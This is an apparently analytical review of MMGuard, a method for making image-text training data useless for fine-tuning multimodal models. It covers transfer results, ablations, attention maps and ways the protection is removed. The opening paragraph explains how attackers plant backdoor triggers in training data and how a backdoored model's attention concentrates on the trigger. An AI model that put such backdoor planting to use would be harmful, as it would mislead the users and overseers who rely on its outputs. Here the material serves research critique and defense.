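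Backdoors provide a more realistic example. An attacker plants one by adding a trigger, such as a small pattern in the picture, to some of the training examples and pairing it with a chosen answer. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) plotted the attention of multimodal models fine-tuned on such data. On images with the trigger, attention shifted progressively across layers from task-relevant content to the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that this concentration appears only on inputs with the trigger and varies greatly between heads, with a small set attending to the trigger far more than to other tokens.

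So altered data can redirect attention without any attention loss, which makes the basic idea behind MMGuard plausible. But an attacker normally wants a backdoored model to answer clean inputs correctly, so that nobody notices the backdoor. Such a model's attention can shift greatly between clean inputs and inputs with the trigger while the model still does well on clean ones. Zhao and colleagues want the model to do badly on clean inputs, and their theorem doesn't distinguish between these two outcomes. MMGuard also does less to make the model rely on what it inserts, because it keeps the correct answers and chooses the words separately for each example.

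### Results on unseen models

A data owner usually doesn't know which model someone will fine-tune, so Zhao and colleagues prepared the data with two surrogates, Qwen3-VL-4B and MiniCPM-V-4, and then fine-tuned five other models on it. For the attention objectives, the most important comparison is with plain noise, meaning image noise and inserted words without an attention term.

The table gives accuracy on clean test questions for selected models and datasets, including some where the objectives added little. DocVQA has questions about scanned documents.

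| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | Plain noise | Bridge objective | Shift objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, MMStar | 49.7% | 60.7% | 58.0% | 56.3% | 54.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, MMStar | 43.3% | 51.7% | 50.3% | 45.7% | 45.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, RealWorldQA | 54.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% | 54.9% | 56.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, DocVQA | 36.5% | 45.0% | 40.5% | 41.0% | 40.5% |
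| GLM-4.1V-9B, RealWorldQA | 27.5% | 67.3% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 61.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, TextVQA | 0.0% | 85.0% | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% |

The first column matters because the owner wants fine-tuning to be useless. On MMStar, clean fine-tuning improved Llama by 11 points. Plain noise reduced that gain by 2.7 points, the bridge objective by 4.4 and the shift objective by 6.7, so Llama still gained 4.3 points from the best-protected data. InternVL gained nothing on RealWorldQA with the bridge objective, but GLM kept 82 of the 85 points it gained on TextVQA. GLM scored zero before fine-tuning, probably because it didn't answer in the required format, since a base model that couldn't read at all would be unlikely to reach 85% after 800 training examples. Noise and inserted words can't hide that format because every answer shows it.

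Simpler methods sometimes lowered scores more than the attention objectives did. On RealWorldQA, inserted words alone brought GLM down to 60.1%, below its score with either attention objective. On TextVQA, image noise alone brought Llama down to 77.5%, compared with 78.0% for the shift objective. On DocVQA, plain noise was slightly more effective than the bridge objective for InternVL.

The test sets are also small. RealWorldQA has 153 test questions, which gives a standard error of about 4 points for a single score. MMStar has 300, VQA-RAD (questions about medical images) has 451, and the other three datasets have 200 each. Llama's 4-point difference on MMStar between plain noise and the shift objective is 12 questions. If exactly one of the two fine-tuned models answered correctly on a fifth of the questions, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 8 questions, even without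 counting variation between training runs.

In a May 2026 preprint, Zhao and colleagues discuss cases where protection from a single source raised accuracy. With image noise alone, Llama scored 61.4% on RealWorldQA, against 56.6% on clean data. They say these gains are not statistical noise and that the altered images acted as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. That could be true, but the rise on this test amounts to about seven questions.

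The evidence for the attention objectives is stronger across several datasets taken together. GLM averaged 76.1% over all six datasets after clean fine-tuning, 72.6% with plain noise, 70.7% with the bridge objective and 70.6% with the shift objective. Both objectives lowered the score more than plain noise did on every dataset, though by half a point or less on two of them. The objectives therefore seem to have a real extra effect of about two points for this model, which is smaller than the 3.5-point drop from plain noise alone.

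Protection is much stronger when the data owner's surrogate is the same model that is later fine-tuned. When Qwen3-VL-4B filled both roles, its TextVQA score was about 87% after clean fine-tuning, 78% with the bridge objective and 73% with the shift objective. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model from the same family which was not the surrogate, lost only 0 to 5 points across the datasets. A variant that makes the examples harder to fit instead of easier caused the largest drop on TextVQA, to about 58%. However, it also keeps the training loss high, which is a clear sign to the person fine-tuning that something is wrong with the data.

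### Which parts matter

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributes, and averaged accuracy over the six datasets. Lower accuracy again means better protection, and all figures are approximate.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image noise alone | 71% |
| Inserted words alone | 73% |
| Both, without an attention term | 70% |
| Both, with the bridge objective | 66% |
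| Bridge objective, without image noise | 72% |
| Bridge objective, without inserted words | 69% |

The attention term lowered accuracy by 4 points when the data contained both noise and words, but by only 1 or 2 points when they contained just one of these. This fits the idea that the term links the noise to the words. Removing either loss on the answer tokens reduced protection by about 2 points, and removing the loss that ties the words to the patches reduced it by about 1.

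These differences are no larger than those from changing the weight on the attention term. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2, the bridge objective gave about 65%, 65%, 66%, 68% and 63%, respectively. Zhao and colleagues attribute the dip in protection to competition with the training loss. The averages may instead vary by two or three points for unrelated reasons, in which case the smaller effects in the table mean little. The shift objective improved steadily with its weight, reaching about 54% at a weight of 2. That change is too large to dismiss as chance and is probably the paper's best evidence that the attention term has an effect.

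Applying the attention term to the first layer alone worked best, with averages of about 64% for the bridge objective and 63% for the shift objective. Including more layers raised these averages to as much as 68% and 67%. Zhao and colleagues think that images and text become connected early in the language model, so changes to attention in deeper layers come too late to redirect the answer. This explanation fits poorly with the patching results for Qwen3-VL-4B, where information about spatial relations moved from image tokens to question tokens only in the middle layers. A simpler explanation is that the first layer is the easiest to influence through the input because no other layers come between them.

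None of these ablations changes only the attention target. The lesson from the wrong-region experiments of 2020 also applies here. If drawing attention to randomly chosen patches protected the data just as well, the link between attention and noise would not be the reason the method works.

### One photograph of a bicycle lane

The attention maps in the paper come from one representative sample, a street scene with the question "Is there a dedicated bicycle lane?" and the answer "Yes". On the clean version, the answer attends mostly to the road. On the protected versions, it attends to patches near the sky and a streetlight, which also have the most noise. Attention to the rest of the image falls, while attention to the original text stays about the same.

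The bridge objective was designed to do this, but one chosen example can't show how often it happens. The answer is also one word long, so the paper's formula misses the position that predicts it. The chart accompanying the maps shows zero attention on noisy patches for the clean photograph because that photograph has no noisy patches. It doesn't measure how much attention the same patches got without the noise.

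The layers where attention peaks are also puzzling. The answer's attention to the inserted words peaks near layer 15 with the bridge objective, and its attention to the noisy patches peaks near layer 30 with the shift objective. Both peaks are far above the few early layers that the attention term covers. Changes in those early layers may well affect later layers, but the theorem does not extend to such effects.

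A more direct test would compare how a model fine-tuned on protected data and one fine-tuned on clean data attend to the same clean test images. If MMGuard works by redirecting attention, the model trained on protected data should attend less to the relevant regions, and it should do worse mainly on the questions where this happens. If its attention is similar to the other model's and it has just learned less from the examples, the easy-example explanation is enough.

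### Removing the protection

Someone who suspects that data are protected can try to clean them before training. Ordinary processing, such as blurring the images or removing punctuation, left gaps of up to about 11 points between models trained on protected data and models trained on clean data processed the same way. Dedicated methods left smaller gaps, about 4 points after cleaning the images and 3 to 8 points after having a language model rewrite the text. Compressing the images and rewriting the text together brought the gap below 4 points on all three datasets tested, which is hard to distinguish from no protection with test sets of this size.

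Zhao and colleagues point out that this kind of cleaning takes a lot of compute. But the rewriting used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, and someone with enough compute to fine-tune a vision-language model probably has enough to run Qwen3-8B over the training questions.

Adversarial training is a worse option for people training on protected data. It alters each image during training to raise the loss, so that the model learns to withstand small changes. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) found that this defeats the original error-minimizing noise in image classifiers, and proposed noise that keeps the loss low even after these changes. Against MMGuard, adversarial training closed the gap on RealWorldQA, but it also lowered accuracy on clean data by about 28 points. The resulting model scored nearly 18 points lower than one trained on the protected data with ordinary fine-tuning.

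Mixing clean examples from elsewhere into the protected data gradually weakened the effect. On TextVQA, accuracy with the bridge objective was about 75% at the lowest share of protected data and 71% when all the training data was protected. A larger share of protected data also leaves fewer clean examples to learn from, so this decline doesn't show that the protected examples do any harm. Separating the two explanations would require training another model on only the clean part of each mixture.
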